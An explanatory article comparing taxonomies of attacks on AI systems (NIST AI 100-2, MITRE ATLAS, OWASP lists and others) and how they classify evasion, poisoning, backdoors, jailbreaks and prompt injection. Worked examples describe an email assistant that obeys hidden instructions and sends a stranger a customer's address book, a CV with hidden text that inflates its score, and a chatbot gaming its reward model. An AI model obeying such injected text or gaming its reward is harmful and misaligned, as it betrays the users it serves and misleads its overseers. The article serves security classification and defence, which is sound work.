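# Taxonomies of attacks on AI systems, and how they classify attacks on predictive and generative models

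## What it means to classify an attack on an AI system

To specialists, an attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make a machine learning system fail, leak information or do something its owner has forbidden, by exploiting the fact that it learned its behaviour from data. Researchers call the study of these attacks adversarial machine learning. Classifying an attack means placing it in a named category according to stated rules, and a taxonomy is the set of categories and rules.

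Taxonomies of attacks on AI systems cover deliberate attacks on the model itself. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), excludes failures that nobody caused on purpose, such as plain inaccuracy, and leaves attacks on the surrounding servers and software to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies. For example, these taxonomies cover a spammer wording an advertisement to get past a company's spam filter, but not a thief switching off the filter with a stolen password, because the thief has attacked a computer rather than the model.

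### Training, deployment and two kinds of model

Machine learning has two stages, training and deployment. During training, an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds) to reduce its error on example data. During deployment, people use the trained model on new data.

Predictive AI, such as a spam filter, maps an input to a label, a score or a forecast. The filter's developers gather messages that people have labeled as spam or legitimate, the training algorithm learns which words go with which label, and the deployed filter labels each new message. Generative AI, such as a chatbot, produces new content. The model behind a chatbot typically trains on enormous amounts of unlabeled text, on tasks such as predicting the rest of a passage, and further training then adapts it to its job. In deployment, it might write a letter to a landlord. The filter's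 mistakes are easy to count because each message has a correct label, but the chatbot's letter has no single correct version to compare it with, so a taxonomy that rests on counting mistakes fits the chatbot badly.

Security specialists classify attacks by whether they damage a system's availability, integrity or confidentiality. Availability means that users get timely and reliable service. An attacker damages a spam filter's availability by making it block so much honest mail that its owner switches it off. Integrity means that the system does its intended job rather than the attacker's, so getting even one piece of spam into an inbox damages it. Confidentiality means that restricted information stays restricted. An attacker damages it by working out from the filter's responses that a particular email was among its training examples. An attacker can do the same kinds of harm to a chatbot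 by making it very slow, steering it into false answers or extracting private training text. NIST lists attacks on confidentiality under "privacy". Vassilev and colleagues explain that the field has come to use that word both for secrets about the model, such as its parameters, and for training data that its outputs expose.

### Four questions about the attacker

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) defines a threat model as a profile of attackers that covers their motivation and capabilities. In detail, the profile specifies what the attacker wants, what they can change, what they know, and at which stage they act.

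The attacker's aim is partly a matter of which property they want to damage, but it also has a degree of precision. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, separate two things here. One is whether the attacker cares about particular inputs or would be happy with any. The other is whether they need a particular wrong answer: someone who tampers with a stop sign may want a car's vision system to read it as a speed limit sign, or may be content with any misreading. (For a spam filter with two labels this second distinction disappears, since there is only one wrong answer to give.)

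An attacker may be able to change the training data, the model's parameters, the source code of the learning algorithm, or the inputs at deployment. Some attackers can only send the model queries and see its answers. How much the attacker can change also matters. Barreno and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Kearns and Li about an attacker who completely controls a fraction β of the training examples. If the learner has to keep its error rate below ε, the attacker can in general prevent this once β reaches ε/(1 + ε). For a filter that may err on 10% of messages, that is about 9% of the training set. This is a worst-case bound for one formal model of learning, so it gives a sense of scale but not a safety margin for any real filter. Attackers also face constraints, such as having to keep malicious code working after disguising it.

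An attacker's knowledge of the system is classed as white-box, black-box or gray-box. A white-box attacker knows everything: the training data, the features (the aspects of an input that the model takes into account, such as the words in a message), the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. Few real attackers know this much, but testers assume it to see the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and works from its responses. Gray-box attackers fall in between. A typical one knows the features and the type of model but not the training data or the parameters, so they collect similar data, train a substitute model, perfect the attack on it and then try it on the real target. Biggio and Roli doubt that anyone attacks with no knowledge at all. Someone attacking a malware detector, for example, knows what it is for and needs some idea of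 the features it uses, because adding code that never executes has no effect on a detector that monitors programs as they run.

The last question is at what stage the attack takes place, which is usually either training or deployment. Backdoor attacks involve both, because the attacker plants a hidden behaviour during training and activates it during deployment by sending an input that contains the trigger.

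Biggio and Roli write the answers as a single optimisation problem:

$$D^{\star} \in \arg\max_{D' \in \Phi(D)} A(D', \theta)$$

Here D is the set of inputs or training examples that the attacker starts from, Φ(D) is every altered version within the attacker's power, θ is what the attacker knows, and A measures how well an altered version serves the attacker's goal. The best attack is the altered version with the highest A. Changing Φ or θ changes the problem, and a defence that works for one problem may not work for another. Biggio and Roli give the example of Šrndić and Laskov, who reported in 2013 that their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector, and credited the nonlinearity. Biggio and colleagues then defeated nonlinear models by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input moves the model's score most.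 Šrndić and Laskov later used the same method to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable too. The 2013 figure was low because the attack was weak, but without a stated threat model it was easy to read as evidence of a strong defence.

A spammer whose watch advertisements keep landing in junk folders might replace typical spam words with less common synonyms. Barreno and colleagues call this attacker the shifty spammer. The spammer wants an integrity violation, in which the filter labels spam "legitimate". The attack is targeted if one particular advertisement has to arrive, and indiscriminate if any of twenty will do. The spammer can change only the text of their own messages, and only so far, because a heavily disguised advertisement sells fewer watches. They may have any level of knowledge about the filter. A spammer who only sends test messages to their own mailbox works black-box,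 while one who had obtained the weight that a simple filter gives each word would be white-box and would start with the most heavily weighted words. The attack takes place at deployment, after the filter has been trained. An attack with these properties is now called evasion.

Suppose instead that the filter retrains regularly on incoming mail. The spammer sends harmless messages that use the words of next month's advertisement in a different order, and a filter that ignores word order learns to treat those words as signs of legitimate mail. The aim and the result are the same as before, an advertisement for watches in somebody's inbox, but the attack is now data poisoning because the spammer has acted on the training data. An analyst who has only the message in the inbox cannot tell which of the two attacks produced it.

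### From spam filters to today's schemes

Biggio and Roli date the field from 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few changes in wording could get spam past simple filters and leave it readable. Many researchers date it from 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that imperceptible changes to a picture could fool image-recognition networks, but Biggio and Roli call this a misconception.

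The first classification of lasting influence came two years later. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) classified attacks along three axes, using as their running example an intrusion detector, a program that labels network traffic as normal or hostile. The influence axis separates causative attacks, which alter the training process, from exploratory attacks, which probe for weaknesses without altering it. The specificity axis runs from targeted to indiscriminate. The security violation axis separates integrity attacks, in which hostile traffic passes as normal, from availability attacks, which cause so many errors that the system becomes useless. Two values on each axis give eight classes. In this vocabulary, the shifty spammer is an exploratory integrity attacker, and the one who sends the reordered messages is a causative integrity attacker.

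Researchers extended this scheme over the following decade, and the version that Biggio and Roli set out includes the grades of knowledge and a third kind of violation, privacy. Most of the structure is still present in NIST's taxonomy:

| Axis | 2006 | 2017 | 2025 (NIST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Causative or exploratory | Training data or test data | Training or deployment, with a separate list of capabilities |
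| Violation | Integrity, availability | Integrity, availability, privacy | The same three, plus misuse for generative systems |
| Specificity | Targeted to indiscriminate | The same, plus specific or generic error | No axis of its own; survives in names such as "targeted poisoning" |
| Knowledge | A topic of discussion, not an axis | White-, gray- and black-box | White-, gray- and black-box |
| Type of system | None | None | Predictive or generative |

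Later taxonomies of attacks have kept some older terms but changed what they cover. Suppose a merchant corrupts a filter's training so that it blocks one message from a competitor. Barreno and colleagues (2010) classify this as a targeted availability attack because a legitimate message fails to arrive. NIST's taxonomy classifies targeted poisoning, which changes the model's prediction on a few chosen inputs, as an integrity attack, and the merchant's attack fits that description closely. An analyst who kept the older label "availability" would probably misclassify the attack under NIST's taxonomy.

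The gaps in a taxonomy also change over time, and an empty cell may only mean that nobody has yet published the attack. Biggio and Roli's summary table has an empty cell for attacks on availability at deployment. Barreno and colleagues had already imagined one in 2010, a flood of emails with images that would tie up a filter's slow image-processing step. NIST now has a category for similar attacks, called energy-latency attacks, which increase a model's computation and delay.

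The older schemes all assume a classifier, a model that puts each input into one of a fixed set of classes. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues defined a machine learning system as one that looks for a function from events to classes. Their 2010 paper covers only two classes and leaves further ones to future work. Biggio and Roli limit their framework to supervised learning, in which every training example has a label. The questions about stage and knowledge carry over to a chatbot fairly easily. The violations carry over less well, since "hostile input that passes as normal" assumes a model built to distinguish hostile input from normal input. A user who talks a chatbot into writing malware has not slowed it down or extracted confidential information. One could call the result an integrity violation, but the user received exactly what they asked for, and the harm falls on other people. Cisco,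 whose staff co-wrote the 2025 NIST report, describes misuse as a fourth attacker objective unique to generative AI.

### What taxonomies are for, and what makes one good

People who design or test a system use a taxonomy in threat modelling, as a checklist of attacks to consider. People who handle incidents use one so that their records can be combined and compared. *How to systematically classify computer security intrusions* (1997) offered its categories for incident reports, statistics and warning bulletins, and Europol's *Common Taxonomy for Law Enforcement and CSIRTs* (CSIRTs are the teams that respond to computer security incidents) is similarly meant to harmonise reports to the authorities. A label can also narrow the choice of defence. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues paired causative attacks with regularisation, a penalty on complicated models that limits a poisoner's influence, and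 exploratory attacks with keeping information about the system secret, though they called these pairings speculative. People who write rules also need agreed terms. Vassilev and colleagues want their taxonomy to inform other standards and practice guides, but stress that it is voluntary and sets no legal requirement.

*A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (Howard and Longstaff, 1998) sets out criteria that are still useful for judging a taxonomy. Its categories should be mutually exclusive, exhaustive, unambiguous, repeatable (the same case gets the same label whoever applies it), accepted and useful. Plain lists of attack names, which were popular then, fail most of these criteria. For example, they commonly had separate entries for "virus" and "logic bomb" (code that does its damage when some condition is met), although a virus can contain a logic bomb.

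The same criteria are hard to meet when classifying attacks on AI systems. Biggio and Roli note that an attacker who knows little about a model can first extract information about it and then use that information in another attack, so a single incident may need two labels, one for model extraction and one for evasion. Ambiguous terms are harder to spot than overlapping categories. Biggio and Roli use "targeted" for an attack on particular inputs, but they note that other authors use it for an attack that seeks a particular wrong answer, so two careful people could both write "targeted" in an incident record and mean different things. Howard and Longstaff expected any taxonomy to fall short somewhere, since it only approximates reality, so the sensible test is whether it meets the criterion that matters most for its intended use. For example, overlapping categories do little harm in a designer's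 checklist but can seriously distort statistics.

The first step is therefore to choose a taxonomy that suits the purpose of the classification. The second is to decide whether the target is a predictive model, a generative model or an agent, meaning a system in which a generative model repeatedly chooses actions and calls tools, because NIST's categories depend on the type of system. The third is to place the attack in a category for predictive models, one for generative models and agents, or one that applies to both. If a colleague or regulator uses another taxonomy, the label must be translated into its terms. A second person should also classify the attack independently to see whether they agree. The label can then be used in decisions about defending a system, disclosing a flaw or applying a law.

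## Choosing a taxonomy: what each one classifies

Suppose a company offers its customers an assistant that reads their email and can send replies. A stranger emails one customer a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant obeys them and sends the stranger the customer's address book. An analyst using NIST's taxonomy would classify this by the attack, indirect prompt injection, and the property it damaged, privacy. Using MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacker behaviour from an American non-profit research organisation, the analyst would describe a chain of steps, which might begin with the stranger finding out what tools the assistant has and end with the assistant emailing the address book. From the latest Top 10 list by OWASP (2026), a non-profit community that works on software security, the analyst would probably choose "Excessive Agency", the risk that a company gives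 a model more power to act than its job requires.

All of these classifications are correct, but they suit different people. A researcher comparing defences needs to know the class of attack, an incident team needs to know the steps of the attack, and a developer close to launch needs to know which weakness to fix first.

### NIST AI 100-2: classes of attack

NIST's taxonomy classifies types of attack, such as membership inference, regardless of who carries them out or whether anyone has yet done so outside a laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues sort these attack classes by the type of system, the stage at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. They draw one diagram for predictive AI and another for generative AI. Each goal is a circle, ringed by the capabilities that serve it, and each attack class is connected to the capabilities it needs.

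For predictive models, the ring has six capabilities. Five are familiar, ranging from control of the training data to the ability to send queries. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction on the attacker, who can add examples to the training set but cannot choose their labels. Researchers call attacks under this restriction clean-label attacks. For generative models, there are four capabilities, including resource control, which has no predictive counterpart. An attacker with resource control can change the documents or web pages that a model reads while it runs. The stranger in the email example has only this capability. Because they never query the assistant themselves, the attack is an indirect prompt injection rather than a direct prompting attack.

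An analyst can therefore largely classify an attack by using the type of system to choose the diagram, the attacker's goal to choose the circle, and the attacker's capability to choose the class. The attacker's knowledge matters less. White-box and gray-box attackers who alter the same input are both committing evasion, although black-box evasion has its own entry. The kind of data, such as images, text or audio, does not affect the label.

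The 2025 edition also gives the classes identifiers. In *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a set of slides on the new edition, Vassilev (2025) expects the identifiers to help people cite attacks precisely, build products that check compliance and teach courses. Each identifier starts with "NISTAML" (AML stands for adversarial machine learning), followed by two digits for a heading or three for a class.

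| Heading | Identifier | Classes listed for predictive AI | Classes listed for generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability violations | NISTAML.01 | 4 | 3 |
| Integrity violations | NISTAML.02 | 7 | 6 |
| Privacy compromises | NISTAML.03 | 4 | 9 |
| Misuse violations | NISTAML.04 | None | 1 |
| Supply chain attacks | NISTAML.05 | 1 | 1 |

These 36 entries use only 23 different class identifiers, because many classes appear more than once. The index lists prompt injection, NISTAML.018, under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, although its number looks like that of an availability attack. An incident record that contains only "NISTAML.018" therefore does not show the attacker's goal. Model poisoning has three identifiers, one each under availability, integrity and supply chain attacks. The supply chain heading describes the attacker's route to the model rather than a goal. The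 safest habit is to record the heading, the class and the type of system together.

The index also omits some of the attacks that the report covers. In fine-tuning circumvention, an attacker slightly retrains a generative model to remove its refusals. Vassilev and colleagues describe this attack and include it in their diagram, but give it no identifier. They also say that model extraction applies to generative models, but the index lists it only for predictive ones. Anyone who builds a checklist from the index alone will miss both. Since June 2025, NIST's catalogue page for the report has carried a notice of an error on page x, the first page of the index, to be corrected in a future revision.

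Vassilev and colleagues chose their classes from a review of the research literature, conversations with experts and their own work, and they aimed to cover the attacks that are most widely studied and currently effective. They don't claim to be exhaustive, which would be hard in a field that produced more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024. This approach suits a research vocabulary, but an attack's presence in the taxonomy is not evidence that criminals use it, and the taxonomy doesn't mark which attacks they do use.

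#### What changed between editions

The taxonomy began as a draft for comment (NIST, 2019), which NIST replaced with a new draft in March 2023. NIST published what it calls the 2023 edition in January 2024. It released the 2025 edition on 24 March 2025 and said it planned to update the report every year. In November 2026 its catalogue page still listed the 2025 edition, so the annual schedule had slipped.

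According to NIST, the main revisions are the index and a restructured section on generative AI. Some changes in that section alter what a label means. In the 2023 edition, the attacker's fourth goal for generative systems was "abuse", which Vassilev and colleagues defined as repurposing a system's intended use to achieve the attacker's own objectives. Their examples were hate speech, incitement and malicious code. The 2025 edition replaces abuse with "misuse enablement", which means deliberately getting round technical restrictions the system's owner has imposed.

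The 2023 definition depends on what the attacker does with the system, and the 2025 definition on whether the attacker got past a restriction. Someone who makes hateful pictures with an unrestricted image generator fits the 2023 definition fairly well but not the 2025 one, because there was no restriction to get past. A pupil who persuades a homework chatbot to write a poem about a dog, when it was instructed to discuss only mathematics, seems to meet the 2025 definition even though the request is harmless. Vassilev and colleagues justify the change on the grounds that people get around restrictions in much the same ways whatever harm the restrictions are meant to prevent, so a taxonomy of attacks can classify the methods without listing the harms. That seems right for a security taxonomy, but it means that "abuse" in older records and "misuse" in newer ones should not be counted as one category.

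The 2025 edition also dropped a section on deserialization, the step in which a program rebuilds a model from a saved file. Several common file formats allow the file to run code during this step, so an attacker can publish a model that takes over the computer of whoever loads it. The 2025 edition limits its supply chain category to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, which excludes malicious model files. Vassilev still warned about such files in slides from the same spring.

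The 2023 edition named evasion among the predictive attacks that carry over to generative AI. In a smaller change, the 2025 edition leaves it out of the equivalent sentence, although NIST's announcement of that edition lists evasion attacks for generative systems. A reader who starts from the announcement won't find an evasion entry in the generative half of the index.

By design, the NIST taxonomy also does not rank attacks by likelihood or severity, or record the order of an attacker's steps. If an incident began with a stolen password and ended with a poisoned model, the taxonomy has a label only for the poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues also decline to recommend how much risk an organisation should accept.

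### MITRE ATLAS: what attackers do

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) can describe a whole incident. Its main units are tactics (the attacker's immediate aims) and techniques (the methods used to reach them), and some techniques have sub-techniques. An incident usually falls under several tactics and several techniques. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how attackers behave in ordinary computer networks.

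Release 2026.07 of ATLAS has sixteen tactics. MITRE links fourteen of them to tactics in ATT&CK: reconnaissance, resource development, initial access, execution, persistence, privilege escalation, defense evasion, credential access, discovery, lateral movement, collection, command and control, exfiltration and impact. The other two are specific to AI. AI Model Access means gaining some form of access to the model, such as full knowledge of its internals, use of a product built on it, or physical access to the place where its sensors collect data. AI Attack Staging means preparing the attack on the model, for example by training a substitute model, poisoning the target or crafting inputs.

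A tactic in ATLAS is an aim, so the same act can fall under different tactics. Poisoning training data counts as staging if the attacker is setting up a later attack, and as persistence if the aim is to keep a foothold after the victim changes every password. An analyst has to judge why the attacker took each step, and the evidence may not be enough to determine the reason.

ATLAS has a wider scope than NIST's taxonomy. Using a stolen password to switch off a spam filter is outside NIST's taxonomy, but ATLAS classifies stealing the password as credential access. ATLAS is therefore better for reconstructing real incidents, in which attackers often combine ordinary intrusion with attacks on the model. However, it is a worse guide to what is special about machine learning, because most of its tactics also apply to systems without a model.

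The current release of ATLAS includes tactics for command and control (sending instructions to systems the attacker has already compromised) and lateral movement (going from one compromised system to others nearby), though some secondary descriptions say it lacks them. Those descriptions were presumably accurate when written. According to MITRE's dates, it created Command and Control in April 2024 and Lateral Movement in October 2025. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives a total of fifteen tactics in its September 2025 release notes, which is consistent with a catalogue that had Command and Control but not yet Lateral Movement.

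#### How ATLAS grades its evidence

The September 2025 release also introduced a maturity grade for techniques. MITRE uses three:

| Grade | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Feasible | Researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting |
| Demonstrated | A red team (people hired to attack a system as a test) or a similar demonstration has shown that it works on a realistic AI-enabled system |
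| Realized | A real attacker has used it in an incident against an AI-enabled system |

NIST's taxonomy has no equivalent of these grades, which are probably the best reason to use ATLAS when deciding what to test. The grades measure the evidence for a technique, not its difficulty or how often it is used. MITRE grades searching journals and conference papers for details of a victim's AI as only Feasible, although anyone with access to a library could do it, and a single incident is enough for a technique to be graded Realized. A technique can also have a higher grade than one of its sub-techniques. Acquiring public AI artifacts, such as models, data and software, is Realized, while the sub-technique of acquiring datasets is only Demonstrated. An analyst should therefore quote the grade of the most specific entry that fits.

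The lowest grade, Feasible, also fits poorly with a MITRE fact sheet that describes ATLAS as a catalogue based on real-world observations and realistic demonstrations, because a technique known only from an academic experiment is neither. Readers who want a catalogue that matches this description can exclude the Feasible entries with the maturity filter now available on the ATLAS website.

#### Keeping up with ATLAS

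ATLAS changes much faster than NIST's taxonomy. In September 2025 it had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with sixteen outside organisations helped add or develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies, with particular attention to agents and large language models. MITRE has also moved to monthly releases. It sometimes renames techniques, as in September 2025, when "LLM Plugin Compromise" became "AI Agent Tool Invocation". A record should therefore give the release as well as the technique, because an older name may no longer be in the current catalogue.

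The sixteen organisations include Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Siemens, a hospital company and several large banks. Such companies see many attacks, but only the kinds that companies like them receive. The catalogue may therefore reflect the experience of a school or a small charity less well. This is an inference from the list of members, not a measured bias.

ATLAS's links to ATT&CK also need checking. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April records that ATT&CK split its Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. ATLAS release 2026.07 still has a single Defense Evasion tactic, which links to the old ATT&CK tactic. Security teams that load both catalogues into the same software will have to decide which of the two new tactics each ATLAS Defense Evasion entry belongs to.

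ATT&CK remains the right catalogue when attackers use an AI model, however capable, as a tool against ordinary targets instead of attacking the model itself. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), ATT&CK's October release added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques, along with a campaign in which attackers used AI to help breach Mexican government infrastructure.

### The OWASP lists: which risks to deal with first

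Each entry in an OWASP list is a risk to an application, and OWASP ranks the entries by priority. It has three lists for AI: one for applications built on large language models, one for agents, and an older one for machine learning in general.

Prompt injection ranked first in the 2025 edition of the language model list, followed by sensitive information disclosure, supply chain weaknesses, data and model poisoning, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which a system stores documents for retrieval), misinformation and unbounded consumption. The list mixes different kinds of problems. Prompt injection is an attack. Improper output handling is a mistake developers make when they pass a model's output to other software without checking it. Misinformation can occur without an attacker, as when a model invents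 a court case.

One incident can easily match three or four entries, but that overlap is acceptable in a list of things to fix. A development team can act on "our assistant can send email without asking" more easily than on the name of the attack that would exploit it.

In the 2026 edition, OWASP updated the rankings and widened the coverage. It drew on hundreds of contributors and, for the first time, weighed their judgment against a large body of incident data. Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that supports the list, calls it the risk on which the experts and the incident data agree most clearly. Zenity also worked with MITRE on the agent techniques added to ATLAS in September 2025, so the two schemes' shared emphasis on the dangers of agents is not entirely independent.

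OWASP numbers the entries by rank, so the same number can refer to different risks in different editions. "LLM06" means excessive agency in a report from 2025, but another risk is sixth in the 2026 ranking. A citation therefore needs the year of the edition. The ranking is also an average over many applications, so a risk's rank may not reflect its importance in a particular one. For example, excessive agency is a minor concern for a program that summarises documents and has no tools, regardless of where it ranks.

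The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025, is a separate list for agents. Its entries are agent goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. Several have no close match in NIST's index. For instance, "cascading failures" describes how damage spreads from one agent to others rather than how an attack begins. For a team about to connect a model to a payment system, the agent list is a better place to start than the language model list, though the two overlap.

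The older Machine Learning Security Top 10 is the only OWASP list that fits a fraud detector or a spam filter. It covers familiar attacks such as input manipulation, data poisoning, membership inference and model theft. OWASP published it as a draft in 2023. The announcement of the 2026 language model list mentions mappings to NIST, ATLAS, the agent list and CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses, but does not mention it. The older list can still serve as a short introduction for developers, but NIST's taxonomy has clearer definitions and finer categories for formally classifying an attack on a predictive model.

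### Cisco, AVID and the European documents

Cisco's December 2025 framework puts security and safety in one scheme, so an organisation can keep both kinds of problem in a single register. This helps when the person logging a harmful chatbot answer does not know whether an attacker caused it or the chatbot failed on its own. But the scheme also broadens what counts as an attack category, so an analyst who wants to count only deliberate attacks will have to separate them out.

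The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) collects failures of AI models and systems. It classifies them by whether they concern security, ethics or performance, and separately by the stage of development at which they arise. A recruitment model that marks down women's applications belongs in AVID even though nobody attacked it, but NIST's taxonomy excludes such a case.

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, mapped threats to AI in 2020 by the assets they endanger and the stage of the system's life. The mapping also includes accidents, power failures and natural disasters, so it suits an organisation assessing everything that could go wrong. ETSI, a European standards body, published an ontology of threats to AI in 2022, which is a formal description of the concepts and how they relate. Its 2025 specification sets baseline security requirements for developers and operators of AI systems,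 so it will not help an analyst who needs a name for an attack.

### Matching the scheme to the job

Using more than one scheme is often sensible. An incident team could describe the email attack with ATLAS techniques, add NIST's class so that researchers can find comparable cases, and send the developers the relevant OWASP entry. But each extra label takes time to assign and keep current, so a team with only one purpose is usually better off with one scheme.

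| Job | Scheme to start with | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing research results or stating which attacks a test covered | NIST AI 100-2 | It defines classes by goal and capability, and its text changes rarely |
| Classifying an attack on a fraud detector or other predictive model | NIST AI 100-2 | It has a separate predictive half, while OWASP's machine learning list is a draft from 2023 |
| Reconstructing an incident step by step | ATLAS | It covers ordinary intrusion as well as attacks on the model |
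| Choosing which attacks a red team should try first | ATLAS | Maturity grades separate techniques that attackers have used from laboratory results |
| Deciding what to fix in a chatbot before launch | OWASP language model list, 2026 | It ranks risks and includes design mistakes |
| Reviewing an agent that has tools and permissions | OWASP agent list | It covers delegated privileges, memory and contact between agents |
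| Recording attacks and harmful outputs in one register | Cisco's framework | It joins security and safety |
| Recording failures that may have had no attacker | AVID | It includes ethical and performance failures |
| Assessing every threat to an AI system, including accidents | ENISA's 2020 threat map | It includes physical and unintentional causes |
| Setting baseline security requirements in Europe | ETSI's 2025 specification | It states duties for developers and operators |
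| Describing attackers who use AI against ordinary networks | ATT&CK | The target is not an AI system |

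## Deciding whether the target is predictive, generative or an agent

An analyst who uses NIST's taxonomy has to decide whether the target is predictive or generative before looking up the attack. This is easy for a fraud detector or a chatbot. It is harder when a company uses a large language model (LLM) only to sort complaints into "urgent" and "not urgent", because the model can generate free-form text but is used to choose between two labels.

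People classify a target by the model's mathematics, the form of its output, or how its owner uses it. These criteria give different answers for some ordinary systems.

### Mathematics, output and use

A discriminative model learns p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an input x. For example, a spam filter that uses logistic regression learns a weight for each word, adds up the weights of the words in a message and converts the sum into a probability of spam. It does not estimate how likely the message itself is. A generative model learns the distribution of the data, either p(x) or the joint distribution p(x, y), so it can be used to generate new examples.

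Most predictive models are discriminative, so this rule often gives the expected answer. But it fails for a classic kind of spam filter, naive Bayes, which learns how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and then applies Bayes' rule:

$$p(\text{spam} \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{spam})\, p(\text{spam})}{p(x)}$$

Suppose 40% of a company's mail is spam, and the word "watches" appears in 5% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate mail. Going by that word alone, the probability that a message containing it is spam is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.0006), or about 97%. The filter has learned how often words appear in each kind of mail, so it is a generative model in the mathematical sense, and one could draw random words from it to produce an incoherent advertisement. A spammer would still attack it the same way as the logistic regression filter, by replacing suspicious words.

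The mathematics of an LLM is also awkward for this rule. The model assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one item from a fixed list, given an input, the same form as p(y|x). An LLM therefore writes by making a series of classifications and adding each result to the next input. The mathematical rule is useful in statistics, but it puts a naive Bayes filter in the same class as a chatbot, so it is a poor guide to how someone would attack either.

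Under the output rule, a system is predictive if it gives a score or one of a fixed set of labels, and generative if it produces open-ended content. This matters for security because the form of the output limits what a successful attacker can obtain. For example, an attacker who defeats a two-label filter gets only the wrong label.

To apply the output rule, the analyst should look at what leaves the system after any software checks, rather than at the instructions in the prompt. The company with the complaint sorter may only instruct the model to answer in one word. The model will usually do so, but if the software displays whatever the model produces, an attacker might get it to show staff a link to a fraudulent website. If the software rejects everything except the two permitted labels, the output is fixed.

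Under the use rule, the complaint sorter is predictive because its owner uses it to predict which complaints are urgent. An LLM used for sentiment analysis, such as judging whether a product review is favourable, is also predictive. The rule works well for a finished product but badly for an attack that takes place earlier. For example, someone might publish a poisoned LLM that one company downloads to sort complaints and another to write replies. The use rule would put this single act of tampering in two classes. Labelling the LLM predictive also obscures its ability to follow instructions written in a complaint, which a logistic regression model lacks.

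| System | By mathematics | By output | By use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression spam filter | Discriminative | Predictive | Predictive |
| Naive Bayes spam filter | Generative | Predictive | Predictive |
| LLM complaint sorter whose software accepts only two labels | Generative | Predictive | Predictive |
| LLM complaint sorter whose software displays any text | Generative | Generative | Predictive |
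| Published LLM that nobody has put to use yet | Generative | Generative | Undecided |
| Chatbot | Generative | Generative | Generative |

### Components that cross the line

The phrase "LLM used as a classifier" can describe different systems. A developer can write a prompt that explains the labels and asks the model to choose one. Alternatively, the developer can replace the model's final layer, which scores possible next tokens, with a layer that scores the labels, and train the result on labeled examples. The prompted model follows written instructions, so an instruction hidden in a complaint it is classifying competes with the developer's own. The retrained model produces label scores instead of text. Hidden text can still change its answer, as any change to the input can, but an attacker has less reason to expect the model to follow a hidden instruction.

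A reward model is a predictive model that developers use to train a generative one. They show people pairs of answers from a chatbot and ask which they prefer. They then train the reward model to give each answer a score, r, that fits these choices, commonly through this formula:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores two points higher than answer B, the model predicts that people will prefer A about 88% of the time. The developers then adjust the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way, and Vassilev and colleagues use InstructGPT's training pipeline as their example for LLMs.

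Suppose one of the people comparing answers always chooses the one that praises a particular brand. This person has poisoned the training data of a predictive model, but the public will see the damage in a chatbot. MITRE avoids the difficulty by including manipulated feedback in its general technique for training data poisoning. An analyst using NIST's taxonomy needs to record both the component that the attacker reached and the system in which the damage appeared. (A chatbot may also learn to produce bad answers that the reward model happens to score highly. That resembles evasion, but nobody intended it, so it falls outside NIST's taxonomy.)

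A safety filter is a separate model that checks a user's requests to a chatbot, or the chatbot's answers, and blocks forbidden material. The filter outputs a label, so disguising a request to get it past the filter is an evasion attack. The same message is also an attempted jailbreak of the whole service. One can succeed without the other, for example if the filter passes the request but the chatbot refuses it. A tester who records only the final refusal will miss the filter's failure.

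Developers also use LLMs as judges, which grade the output of other models and often explain the grade in writing. The grade is a prediction of what a human examiner would decide, while the explanation is generated text. Someone who submits an answer with a hidden request for full marks is attacking the judge at deployment. If the developers use the judge's grades to train another model, the same answer also corrupts that model's training, so the stage of the attack depends on which model the record describes.

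### A CV with hidden instructions

Suppose an employer uses an LLM to screen job applications. The employer's software sends the model each CV with a description of the job, and accepts only a whole number from 0 to 100 in reply. Recruiters read the CVs that score 70 or more. One applicant adds an instruction to give the CV a top score, written in white text on a white background. Recruiters can't see it, but the software extracts all the text, and the model gives the CV a 95 instead of the 45 it would otherwise have scored.

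The screening system is predictive in both its output and its use, and the attack's effect is evasion. The applicant changed an input at deployment and obtained a wrong score, much as the spammer with the watches obtained a wrong label. The mechanism is indirect prompt injection. The applicant is not the model's user and controls only a document that the model reads, and the attack works because the model treats part of that document as an instruction.

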